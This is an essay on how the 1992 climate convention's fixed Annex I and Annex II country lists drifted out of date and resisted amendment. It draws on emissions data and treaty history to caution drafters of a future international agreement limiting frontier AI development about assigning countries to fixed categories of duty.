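# The fixed 1992 climate-treaty country lists as a warning for assigning AI restraint duties

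## The 1992 country lists and the question they raise for AI

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the basis of international climate policy. Governments adopted it in New York on 9 May 1992, 155 countries signed it at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that June, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. By 2019 it had 197 parties, including nearly every state in the world. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The drafters knew the treaty would not achieve this by itself, so they wrote it as a framework for later agreements to strengthen. The main ones have been the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015.

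The 1992 climate convention assigns different duties to different countries, using lists that name them. Negotiators call this differentiation. The lists have barely changed since, though the economies of China, South Korea, the Gulf states and others have grown and changed greatly. Some researchers and politicians now want an international agreement to slow or limit the development of the most capable AI systems, and its drafters would also have to decide which duties each country takes on.

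### What each group of countries had to do

Under the general duties in Article 4.1, every party must compile an inventory of its emissions, run programmes to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, cooperate on technology and research, and report. These duties are legally binding, but each government may take its own priorities and circumstances into account. Depledge (2019) observes in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* that this leaves governments considerable freedom to decide how much they do.

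Annex I lists the industrialised countries, including former communist countries that were moving to a market economy. Under Article 4.2, they must adopt national policies to limit emissions, and publish regular, detailed accounts of those policies and of the emissions they expect to result. They must also "aim" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The drafting is convoluted, with the deadline in one sub-paragraph and the baseline in another, and there is broad agreement that the word "aim" makes this a soft target. The Annex I parties met it as a group, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below the 1990 level. But economic collapse in the former communist members caused large declines that offset increases in many of the others.

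The list began to matter more in 1995, when the Berlin Mandate set the terms for the Kyoto negotiations. Annex I parties would negotiate numerical limits on their emissions, and no other party would take on new commitments. From then on, a country's place on the list largely decided whether it would face a binding emissions target. Müller, in *Avoiding Firewall Fundamentalism*, considers this the list's most important use.

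Annex II is a shorter list of the Annex I members that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of advanced market economies. It omits the former communist countries. Annex II parties must give developing countries "new and additional" money, meaning money that does not come out of existing aid budgets, for the full cost of reporting under the treaty. For climate measures, they must cover the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the difference in cost between a low-carbon option and the cheaper high-carbon one. If a coal plant would cost $100 million and a wind farm with the same output $130 million, the incremental cost is $30 million. The developing country pays the other $100 million because it wanted the electricity anyway. The word "agreed" is there because donor governments feared an open-ended commitment. Annex II parties must also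 help particularly vulnerable countries with the costs of adaptation and take practicable steps to pass on clean technology.

The treaty neither lists nor defines developing countries, so in practice negotiators use "developing" and "non-Annex I" interchangeably. Non-Annex I parties have only the general duties, and under Article 4.7 how far they carry these out depends on whether richer countries provide money and technology. Their reporting duties are also lighter. An Annex I party had to submit its first report within six months of joining, while a developing country had three years from either joining or receiving funding. The least developed countries, which the UN defines separately, could choose when to report.

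A government that moved into Annex I would therefore take on a duty to limit emissions and give up its claim to climate money.

### How governments filled the lists

Negotiators in 1992 sorted countries by group membership, although they could have used gross domestic product, historical emissions or emissions per head. Annex I comprised the countries that belonged to the OECD at the time and the "economies in transition", meaning the most economically developed members of the former Soviet Union and the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe. According to Depledge, this method appealed because it was simple and relatively unambiguous. Anyone could check whether a country belonged to the OECD, which avoided the awkward judgement of whether it was "developed".

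Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, agrees that Annex I correlates broadly with the OECD membership of the time, but says that governments identified themselves for the list rather than being assigned to it on predetermined criteria. Her account is mostly compatible with one based on OECD membership, since a government that has joined the OECD has already said something about what kind of country it thinks it is. Türkiye fits the self-identification account poorly. It was put in both annexes as an OECD member, and it always protested that it was at an earlier stage of development than the other Annex I countries and had emitted less. It refused to sign or ratify the convention until the other parties agreed, in 2001, to remove it from Annex II. Neither account includes a written level of income or emissions that would put a country on the list or take it off.

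The treaty text (United Nations, 1992), which marks later changes, lists 43 entries in Annex I and 24 in Annex II. The United States, Japan and Germany are in both. Annex I also includes Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine. Some of the poorer states in that region did not consider themselves developed, so the drafters accommodated them with the clumsy phrase "developed country Parties and other Parties included in Annex I".

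Müller gives China, Singapore and Qatar as examples of emerging or wealthy economies outside Annex I, on the developing-country side. South Korea, Israel, Mexico and Chile are also outside it. They have all joined the OECD since 1992, but the drafters used that year's membership, so joining later did not move them into Annex I. Among the former Soviet republics, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are in Annex I, while the Central Asian states are not, although they do not regard themselves as developing countries.

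Some two decades after the treaty, in a comment on Müller's essay, Depledge defended the division as a fair reflection of the world's broad geopolitical and economic fault lines. She thought the problem was the huge variety of countries outside Annex I. Her defence seems about right for 1992, when the gap between rich and poor countries was sharper and OECD membership was a decent stand-in for being rich. But a stand-in like this is only known to work for the year in which someone checks it. The convention has a procedure for changing the annexes, but, as Müller points out, no material parameter governs it.

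### The principle behind the lists

The annexes put into practice the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). All states share a duty to protect the climate, but they are responsible for different parts of it. Under Article 3 of the UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, parties should act on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries therefore "should take the lead in combating climate change".

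"Respective capabilities" means what each country can do given its money, technology and level of development. The words do not appear in the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text that governments negotiated alongside the treaty. The declaration bases CBDR on states' different contributions to environmental damage and on the technology and money that developed countries command. Article 3 of the treaty does not mention contributions. Rajamani attributes the difference to the greater caution of negotiators writing a binding text. American negotiators in particular proposed several amendments to keep the article from becoming a general rule of international law. The treaty's preamble records that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but the drafters deliberately did not connect this to any responsibility for them.

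Governments spent the three decades after 1992 arguing about why some countries should have heavier duties than others. The answer affects which countries belong on a list and for how long. A country's cumulative emissions change slowly and never go down, but its capability can change a great deal within twenty years. A country that grows rich quickly may soon be able to afford deep cuts while its share of historical emissions is still small. It would then belong among the countries with heavier duties if the lists were based on capability, but not if they were based on past emissions.

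In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, said that the principle takes account of historical and current contributions to emissions, as well as current capabilities and national circumstances. Governments had added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the principle in the Paris Agreement, and the Court concluded from it that a state's status as developed or developing is "not static". China and India had argued that the phrase changed little, because the principle already contained "respective capabilities", and capabilities continually evolve. If they were right, the principle allowed for change from the beginning, and the annexes recorded only how countries stood in 1992.

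The Court then described a spectrum of states, with developed countries at one end, the least developed at the other, and a group in between that includes countries that have advanced considerably since 1992. In a separate opinion, Judge Xue counted 110 states in this middle group and objected that no credible criteria define it. Rajamani concedes this and adds that the climate treaties contain no such criteria for any of their categories.

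### What an agreement to restrain AI would be

An AI restraint regime is an international agreement that limits or slows the development of the most capable AI systems. None exists, but the outline of the proposals is fairly settled. Most are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough proxy for what the model can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training compute that the signatories would raise in steps as they judged the risks manageable. Such a cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms and so get more out of the same amount of compute.

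Even a uniform cap would affect states very unevenly. Few states host companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Finke assumes that the United States leads, that Chinese models are around seven months behind, and that other states may have much less capability, though not a negligible amount. An American or Chinese company would have to change its plans on the day the cap came into force, but a country with little computing power would be unaffected until it built or rented more. Its useful duties would be different, such as reporting large data centres on its territory or refusing to host a developer that wants to escape the cap.

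Finke notes that broad restrictions would give up some of the gains from AI, and assumes that governments expect those gains to include a large and lasting rise in economic growth. Poorer states have reason to fear this, because they need growth more than rich countries do and would be giving it up to contain a danger that companies elsewhere are creating. The climate negotiators of 1992 faced a similar worry about energy, and accepted in the treaty's preamble that developing countries' energy consumption would need to grow. A restraint agreement would probably need an equivalent, such as lighter duties or a promise of access to the benefits. However, Finke considers the gravest risks a threat to all of humanity, including people in states that build no AI, and therefore expects the signatories to press all other states to join.

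### The politics in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of leading AI laboratories called for slower AI development. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the danger of humanity losing control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared the essay and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development. But no binding international agreement limits what AI anyone may train.

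What exists is a conversation between Washington and Beijing. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States; Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the announcement by China's commerce ministry. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, according to a report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days and, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, put it, finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House did announce, on 25 September, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

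Bessent later set out the aims of these talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. They are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The talks could achieve all of these aims without slowing any training run.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing China's state news agency, reports that Xi spoke of working together to prevent security risks and keep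 AI under human control. At the same gathering, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The details of the incident channel were still open that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

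The United States is meanwhile trying to limit China's AI capability by other means. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Such rentals make it harder to sort countries by AI capability, because a country can use computing power located outside its borders.

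If the politics changed and governments negotiated a restraint agreement, they would have good reasons to give countries different duties. The easy way would be to follow the 1992 method, naming the few states that can train frontier models now and giving all others lighter duties. The climate lists went out of date over decades, but an AI list might do so sooner. Finke considers the case of a state, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Can an agreement give countries different duties without leaving them in categories that no longer fit?

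## How far the lists drifted from countries' real position

In 1992 developed countries had the largest share of both past and current emissions. They no longer have the largest share of current emissions. Their share of past emissions is still the largest by some ways of counting and roughly tied by others. How outdated the lists are therefore depends on the measure, and governments that argue about it often use different measures.

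### Emissions in a single year

Annex I countries now produce less than a third of the world's greenhouse gases each year. The UN's environment agency, UNEP (2024), reports that Annex I members of the G20, a group of large economies, produced 28% of the 2022 total, G20 members outside Annex I 48%, and all other countries 25%. Nearly all of Annex I's big emitters belong to the G20, on their own or through the European Union, so the whole list's share cannot be much above 28%.

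The Annex I list covered a much larger share of emissions before governments drew it up than it has since. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) compared the main emissions datasets in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Two of these datasets go back to 1850 and cover the main greenhouse gases. Their totals imply that Annex I countries produced 58% to 60% of emissions between 1850 and 1989, and 38% to 39% since.

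Developing countries in Asia account for most of the change. According to the International Energy Agency's *CO2 Emissions in 2023* (2024), they produced about a quarter of global carbon dioxide in 2000, two-fifths in 2015 and half in 2023. China's emissions passed those of all advanced economies combined in 2020 and were 15% higher by 2023. The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026) shows that only seven countries each produced 2% or more of the world's carbon dioxide in 2024. Four of them (China, India, Iran and Indonesia) are outside Annex I.

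China accounts for more of this drift than all the other fast-growing countries together. According to UNEP, it produced 27% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2022, more than half the total from G20 members outside Annex I. Adding China alone to Annex I would have nearly doubled the list's share of that year's emissions. Adding South Korea and Saudi Arabia would have made little difference, because each produces less than 2% of the world's carbon dioxide.

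The argument, often made by China's defenders, that its emissions are large because its population is large was good in 1992 but is weaker now. The latest Global Carbon Budget, an annual tally by an international team of scientists published in November 2026, puts this year's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at 38.2 billion tonnes, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. China produces 32% of this, the United States 13%, India 8% and the EU 6%. China's share works out to about 9 tonnes a year per person, considerably more than the EU's 5, while the United States emits 14 per person and India 2.

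### Emissions added up since 1850

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so the warming so far depends more on cumulative emissions than on any one year's. Developing countries usually prefer the cumulative measure, and the 1992 lists look more accurate by it.

In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice cited figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Developed countries had produced 57% of the total, three developing regions together 28%, and the least developed countries 0.4%. The IPCC sorts countries by region, not by annex, so its "developed countries" are not exactly those in the treaty's Annex I.

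Many "historical" emissions are recent. About 43% of the carbon dioxide that people released from all sources between 1850 and 2019 dates from 1990 or later, according to the IPCC's *Chapter 2*, on emissions trends. Emissions have since been roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so the six years after the Court's figures end have added about a tenth of the total since 1850.

The lists match countries' shares of past emissions less well than they did in 1992. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU*, calculated that Annex I countries had produced 61% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 1992, with 22% of the world's population. By the end of 2024, their share had fallen to 52%. If this trend continues, countries outside Annex I will have produced the majority by about 2030.

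China's rise relative to the EU shows how quickly cumulative emissions can shift. China's total was 41% of the EU's in 1992 and 80% in 2015. By the end of 2023 it had passed the EU's, at 312 billion tonnes to 303 billion. These totals include carbon dioxide from clearing forests and other changes in land use. Counting only fossil fuels and industry, Beynon and colleagues put the EU slightly ahead at the end of 2024, with 16.7% of the world total to China's 15.8%. But China now emits about 10 billion tonnes a year more than the EU, so it has probably drawn level on that measure during 2026.

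China is much further from overtaking the United States. Evans (2026), in *World's biggest historic polluter*, puts American emissions since 1850 at 542 billion tonnes and Chinese emissions at 336 billion. Evans and Viisainen added the International Energy Agency's projections under current policies to the totals so far and found that China may never catch up. A 2023 *Washington Post* article had predicted that China would overtake the United States in 2050, but that was based on annual emissions staying almost flat for decades. The newer estimate seems more reasonable, though it depends on China's emissions falling steeply. They have barely started to fall, and the Global Carbon Budget team expects a drop of 0.9% this year.

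The Annex I share also depends on what the analyst counts. For the whole period since 1850, Beynon and colleagues find:

- 62% of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry
- 51% to 54% of carbon dioxide once land use is included
- 49% to 51% of all greenhouse gases, again with land use
- 46% of the resulting rise in temperature, which gives less weight to old methane because methane breaks down in about a decade.

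If the count starts in 1990 instead, the Annex I share of the warming falls to 33%. Most analysts of who should pay for climate action start there because the IPCC published its first report that year, and governments could not plead ignorance afterward. But more than half of all emissions came earlier, and they contribute to warming whether or not governments knew they would.

Two further adjustments raise Annex I's share of all greenhouse gas emissions only slightly. Counting colonies' emissions under colonial rule as those of the ruling country raises Britain's total by 70%, but Annex I's share rises only from about 50% to 55% or 56%. Counting emissions where goods are used instead of where they are made adds perhaps 2 or 3 percentage points.

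Even people who work on climate policy tend to overestimate the older industrial countries' share of emissions. Beynon asked dozens of colleagues and contacts, including some climate negotiators, what share of greenhouse gases the 23 Annex II countries had emitted since 1850. Nearly all guessed at least 60%, but the share in the datasets is 36% to 39%. This informal poll of one researcher's acquaintances proves little about governments, but it suggests that some of the confidence in the old lists comes from an outdated picture of who emitted what.

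### Six countries compared

The table compares four countries outside Annex I with two inside it, and adds the United States as a reference point.

| Country | In Annex I? | Income group, 2024 | Greenhouse gases 1850–1989, % of world | Greenhouse gases 1990–2024, % of world | Fossil CO2 in 2023, % of world | Fossil CO2 since 1850, tonnes per current resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Upper-middle | 8 | 19 | 31.8 | 200 |
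| India | No | Lower-middle | 4 | 6 | 8.1 | 45 |
| South Korea | No | High | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Saudi Arabia | No | High | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 550 |
| Türkiye | Yes | Upper-middle | 0.5 | 0.9 | under 1.5 | 150 |
| Ukraine | Yes | Upper-middle | – | – | under 1.5 | 800 |
| United States | Yes | High | 21 | 14 | 13.1 | 1,250 |

The income groups are the World Bank's. The two greenhouse gas columns include land use and are calculated from one of the datasets in Beynon and colleagues, who give separate figures for G20 members. Ukraine is not a G20 member. The 2023 shares come from The Guardian's *The 10 largest emitters were responsible for 69% of global emissions* (2025); Türkiye and Ukraine were not among the ten. The last column is each country's total divided by its present population, rounded. The totals for China, India, Ukraine and the United States come from The Guardian's *Historical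 cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026), and the others are calculated from the shares in Beynon and colleagues.

A fair-minded person could put China on either side of the treaty's divide. It looks badly misplaced when judged by annual emissions, and its share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions was more than twice as high after 1990 as before. But its cumulative emissions of 200 tonnes per resident are slightly below the world average of about 220, and less than a sixth of the American figure. It has moved from the World Bank's low-income group in 1992 to the upper-middle-income group.

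India belongs outside Annex I on almost every measure. Its cumulative emissions per resident are about a fifth of the world average, and it is still a fairly poor country. Only a list based on national totals would give it heavy duties, because those totals reflect a population of more than 1.4 billion. India is the third-largest emitting country, overtook the EU's annual emissions in 2023, and is the only major emitter whose fossil emissions will probably grow this year, according to The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026).

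South Korea and Saudi Arabia are outside Annex I. Their total emissions are small by world standards, but they are rich and their emissions per resident are well above average, both for a single year and since 1850. Qatar and Singapore have so few people that they account for very little of the world's emissions, although both are richer per head than most of Annex I. The lists also separate countries with similar incomes. Bulgaria has been in Annex I since 1992 but reached the World Bank's high-income group only in 2023. Costa Rica reached it a year later and is outside Annex I.

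Türkiye has a fair case for protesting its inclusion in Annex I. It is in the same income group as China and has emitted less per resident since 1850, yet only Türkiye is on the list. Ukraine's 800 tonnes per resident, a figure typical of a rich industrial country, come mostly from Soviet heavy industry. The figure is also high because Ukraine's population has shrunk, so its past emissions are divided among fewer people. In present emissions and income, Ukraine is closer to many countries outside Annex I than to the United States.

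### Whether to count per head

The case for leaving China's classification unchanged depends heavily on counting cumulative emissions per person. China has overtaken the EU in total cumulative emissions, but its emissions per person are a third of the EU's. With land use included, Evans and Viisainen give 227 tonnes per person for China, 682 for the EU and 1,570 for the United States.

Beynon and colleagues reject emissions per head as a measure of historical responsibility because the climate responds to total emissions, however many people produced them. They also imagine two countries with the same emissions per head, one with a million people and the other with a billion. If negotiators held the two equally responsible and billed them equally, each person in the small country would pay a thousand times as much as each person in the large one.

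The example is a good argument against dividing a fixed sum, such as a climate finance target, by emissions per head alone. It is a weaker argument against using emissions per head to decide which countries must limit their emissions. If each of those countries has to cut its national emissions by 20%, a country of a billion people must still cut far more tonnes than a country of a million with the same emissions per head.

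The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel used a method that accounts for both population and total emissions. He assumed that everyone has an equal right to a safe global amount of carbon dioxide, worked out each country's fair share, and counted only what it had emitted beyond that share. By this method, Annex I countries had caused 90% of the world's excess emissions by 2015, so anyone who accepts his premise would find the 1992 list very accurate. Beynon and colleagues object that Hickel's end date and measure of emissions favour developing countries, though they grant that he raises important ethical questions.

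Annual totals show where emissions have to fall to stop warming, while cumulative totals show who caused the warming so far. Per-person figures help show who has had more than a fair share, and income helps show who can afford to act. Because the convention sets no criteria, a government that wants to stay off Annex I can nearly always find a respectable measure that supports its case.

### Two different faults

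Critics of the lists tend to conflate two complaints. One is that some countries are in the wrong group, a problem that grew over time. South Korea and Saudi Arabia are the clearest examples of countries left out of the group with heavier duties, and China is the most important. Türkiye is the opposite case, a country wrongly placed in that group.

The other complaint is that even a well-drawn line can only sort countries into two groups. The countries outside Annex I have produced about half of all greenhouse gases since 1850. The nine that belong to the G20 account for 30% of the world total, while low-income countries account for 2% to 3%. Per resident, Saudi Arabia's cumulative fossil emissions are about twelve times India's. Annex I is almost as mixed, since the United States' figure is about eight times Türkiye's. Annex II divides the members of Annex I, but developing countries have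 no equivalent list.

Updating the membership of Annex I would still leave the categories too broad. If China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia joined, the list would again cover most of the world's annual emissions, but it would group Saudi Arabia with Ukraine and leave India with countries that emit almost nothing. More categories would describe the range better, but a growing country would outgrow a narrower category sooner. If governments then fixed the membership of each category, as they did in 1992, more countries would end up in the wrong one. The same trade-off would apply to an AI agreement with several tiers of countries, where capability can change within months.

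## Why the lists could hardly be amended

The climate convention has procedures for changing its lists, so governments did not need a new treaty to move South Korea into Annex I or Türkiye out of it. But a country can refuse to move, and even if it is willing, in practice the other parties have to agree by consensus. South Korea never offered to move, so it never needed the others' agreement. Türkiye has wanted to leave Annex I for three decades, but the other parties have not let it.

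### The procedures, article by article

Article 4.2(f) is the closest thing the convention has to a mechanism for keeping the lists current. It required the parties to review the available information by 31 December 1998 and consider amending both annexes "as may be appropriate, with the approval of the Party concerned". It set no date for a second review, and a country could refuse to be reclassified however rich it had become. When the review came due at the annual conference in Buenos Aires in November 1998, the case before governments was Türkiye's request for lighter duties, and they postponed a decision.

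Article 4.2(g) lets a country outside Annex I accept heavier duties without a vote or anyone's permission. Its government notifies the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (official record-keeper), that it intends to follow the Annex I rules on limiting emissions. But this does not add the country to the Annex I list, and no country has to volunteer.

Governments change the list itself through Article 16, which uses most of the procedure in Article 15. Any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the conference that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, three-fourths of the parties present and voting can adopt the amendment. Six months after the depositary announces the result, the change applies to every party that has not objected in writing. The procedure is quick by treaty standards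 because no party has to ratify the change.

Under the climate treaty, a party that stays silent about a change to the annexes is treated as accepting it. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), a journal article on the history of these categories, describes such changes as binding only the parties that accept them, but that is the rule for the treaty's main text. Under either rule, an unwilling country can avoid being bound. If three-fourths of the parties voted to put South Korea in Annex I, arguing that the approval requirement in Article 4.2(f) applied only to the 1998 review, South Korea could object in writing within six months, and the amendment would not apply to it.

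Amending the main text, under Article 15, is much slower. After the conference adopts an amendment, three-fourths of all parties must formally accept it, usually by ratifying it at home. The convention now has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union), so an amendment needs 149 acceptances. Even then, it applies only to the parties that have accepted it. Governments have never adopted an amendment to the convention's main text.

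Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol, which lists numerical emissions targets, has the strictest amendment rule. A country must consent in writing to any change that concerns it, and three-fourths of the protocol's parties must then ratify the change. Even if every other party agreed to a target that a country wanted, the country would still have to wait for well over a hundred other governments to ratify it.

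### The missing voting rule

A last-resort vote could let the parties adopt an amendment over the objections of a few governments, but they have never held one. The EU has no vote beyond those of its members, so if all 197 states voted, 148 could adopt an amendment and 50 could block one. The G77 and China, the coalition in which developing countries negotiate, has more than 130 members, so it could defeat any change that its members jointly opposed.

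One reason is that governments never agreed on how to vote. At their first conference in 1995, they could not agree on rule 42 of the convention's draft rules of procedure, which covers the majorities needed for decisions, and they have applied the other draft rules provisionally ever since. Without rule 42, ordinary decisions need consensus. Adopting rule 42 also needs consensus, so a country that wants to keep its veto can block the rule by objecting.

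Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to get around this in 2011 by proposing to write a last-resort vote into the treaty for everything except finance. Raman and Zhu describe the debate over the proposal at the 2013 Warsaw conference in *Interesting discussion on decision making process in the UNFCCC*, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries but reports the negotiations in great detail. Papua New Guinea pointed out that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, allows majority voting. Most developing countries still insisted on consensus, and Saudi Arabia asked why, if voting was so helpful, it should not apply to finance too. A year later in Lima, Ghana argued that it was time to "bite the bullet" and let parties vote (Chiew and Chee 2014, *COP*). Adoption of the rules of procedure was still on the official agenda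 for the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye (UNFCCC, *COP 31*).

A vote on the annexes is legally possible without rule 42, because the treaty itself provides for one. But the vote may take place only when "all efforts at consensus have been exhausted", and the article does not specify who decides when that has happened. India argued in 2011 that the conference must decide this by consensus. If India was right, governments that oppose an amendment can also block the vote on it.

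Consensus is somewhat looser than unanimity. Conference presidents have occasionally declared a decision adopted over one country's protest, as with Bolivia in 2010 and Russia in 2012. It is hard to imagine a president doing this to China, India and Saudi Arabia together. Objections from a large party can block a text, as happened recently at the Antalya conference. Governments there agreed on 36 agenda items but could not adopt the main political text because of a dispute over fossil fuels, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The European Union had refused to support a text that did not acknowledge the role of fossil fuels in climate change.

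### Every change that governments have made

Annex I has grown from 36 entries in 1992 to 43, and Annex II has shrunk from 25 to 24. The convention's official text records each change.

| Change | In force | The country's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic and Slovakia replace Czechoslovakia in Annex I | August 1998 | Successors to a country already on the list |
| Croatia and Slovenia join Annex I | August 1998 | Former Yugoslav republics moving to a market economy and hoping to join the EU |
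| Liechtenstein and Monaco join Annex I | August 1998 | Tiny, rich states that border only Annex I countries |
| Türkiye leaves Annex II | June 2002 | OECD member that had refused to join the convention |
| Malta joins Annex I | October 2010 | EU member since 2004 |
| Cyprus joins Annex I | January 2013 | EU member since 2004 |

Governments agreed to the 1998 additions in December 1997, at the Kyoto conference that set the first binding targets. All six added countries received targets, with Croatia required to cut its emissions by 5% and the other five by 8%. Having a target also gave them access to the protocol's market in emission allowances. Croatia and Slovenia also gained some leniency, because Article 4.6 lets economies in transition measure their cuts from a year other than 1990. Slovenia chose 1986, when its emissions were higher. For the Czech Republic and Slovakia, the change mostly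 updated the list to reflect the breakup of Czechoslovakia.

Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I for a different reason. EU law already limited their emissions, so the listing added few obligations, and it let them share the EU's joint Kyoto target for 2013 to 2020. They gave up their status as developing countries under the convention, but as EU members they probably lost little by doing so.

Apart from the two successor states, the newcomers are Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Malta and Cyprus. All had close ties to the EU or its members, and together they produce far less than 1% of global emissions. None of the fast-growing economies that made the lists out of date has joined. South Korea came closest, in a sense. According to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, it accepted an implicit obligation to "graduate" to more ambitious climate policy when it joined the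 OECD in 1996. It still remained outside Annex I.

### Volunteers who ran into the rules

Some countries outside this small group did offer to take on more. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) studied attempts by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Türkiye to change their position. She found that the rules allowed voluntary moves in principle, but the experience was mixed because of onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about the environmental effect.

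In 1999 Kazakhstan proposed an amendment to add itself to Annex I. Its emissions had fallen steeply along with the Soviet economy, so a target measured against 1990 would have left it with a large surplus of allowances to sell. The other parties did not adopt the amendment. In 2000 Kazakhstan used Article 4.2(g) instead, which required no other party's agreement. The following year the parties accepted that it would count as an Annex I country under the Kyoto Protocol once it ratified the protocol, which it did in 2009. It would still not count as one under the convention.

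This still left Kazakhstan without a numerical target, because the country was not in Annex B. Governments agreed on a target for it in 2012, in a package of amendments for the years 2013 to 2020. The package needed ratification by three-fourths of the protocol's parties and did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

Belarus had the same trouble with ratification. It had been in Annex I from the start but had not joined the convention by the time of the Kyoto conference, so it had no target. It later asked for one, and in 2006 the parties agreed by consensus to an emissions target of 8% below its 1990 level. But too few governments ratified the change before the first Kyoto period ended in 2012, and it never took effect.

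While the Belarusian amendment was still pending, Depledge argued that governments should relax the Annex B procedures to bring in new participants, despite the environmental concerns. Her argument holds up well, because negotiators can deal with surplus allowances by setting a tougher target. The ratification rule delayed every volunteer, whether its target was tough or generous.

Argentina's case was different because it wanted to take on an emissions target while remaining a developing country, and no procedure existed for that. It announced the plan, which covered 2008 to 2012, as host of the 1998 conference. A year later it proposed a target that would have let its emissions rise in proportion to the square root of gross domestic product, so that if the economy grew by 21%, Argentina could emit 10% more. This was a sensible design for a country whose growth was hard to predict.

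But Annex B targets were for Annex I countries, and a country using Article 4.2(g) took on only the convention's softer duties. In 1997, negotiators removed an article on voluntary commitments from the draft Kyoto Protocol after China, India and others objected. Developing countries then kept the subject off the formal agenda at Buenos Aires. Carlos Menem, the Argentine president who had made the offer, left office in December 1999, and his successors did not pursue it.

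### Türkiye's attempts to leave

Consensus can also keep a country in a category it wants to leave, as Türkiye's case shows. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* traces the dispute through the negotiating records. In 1997 Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed deleting Türkiye from both annexes, arguing that it was a "medium developed country" and emitted only a fraction of the Annex I average. Iran and Kuwait supported them. The EU and Australia objected that Türkiye should first show it was willing to accept obligations under the new protocol.

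The EU also wanted all OECD members to adopt commitments, including South Korea and Mexico, which had joined since 1992. Both resisted. South Korea insisted that its position differed from Türkiye's. Mexico rejected any link between membership of another organisation and duties under the convention, although most countries on the list had been put there because they were OECD members.

Over the next few years, some governments opposed Türkiye's removal because of the precedent it would set. In 2001 the parties compromised by removing Türkiye from Annex II but keeping it in Annex I. They also invited all parties to recognise the "special circumstances" that put Türkiye in a different situation from the rest of Annex I. This let Türkiye pay for its first report with money from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that mainly serves developing countries.

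Türkiye joined the convention in 2004, as its 189th party, and the Kyoto Protocol in 2009. It had no Kyoto target, because it had not been a party to the convention when governments drew up Annex B, and it showed little urgency about getting one. It was therefore listed in Annex I without the most important duty that came with the listing. Nobody had planned this, but it roughly matched Türkiye's position between the two groups.

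Iceland obtained a different kind of exception, one that left the lists unchanged. It argued that in a very small economy a single factory could raise national emissions by a large percentage. In 2001 the parties agreed that some countries could leave certain industrial projects out of their Kyoto totals. To qualify, a country had to have produced less than 0.05% of Annex I emissions in 1990, and the project had to add more than 5% to the country's emissions. The exempted amount was capped at 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Only Iceland and Monaco claimed the exemption. Governments could evidently agree on a category based on measured thresholds when the stakes were small and the category reduced a country's duties.

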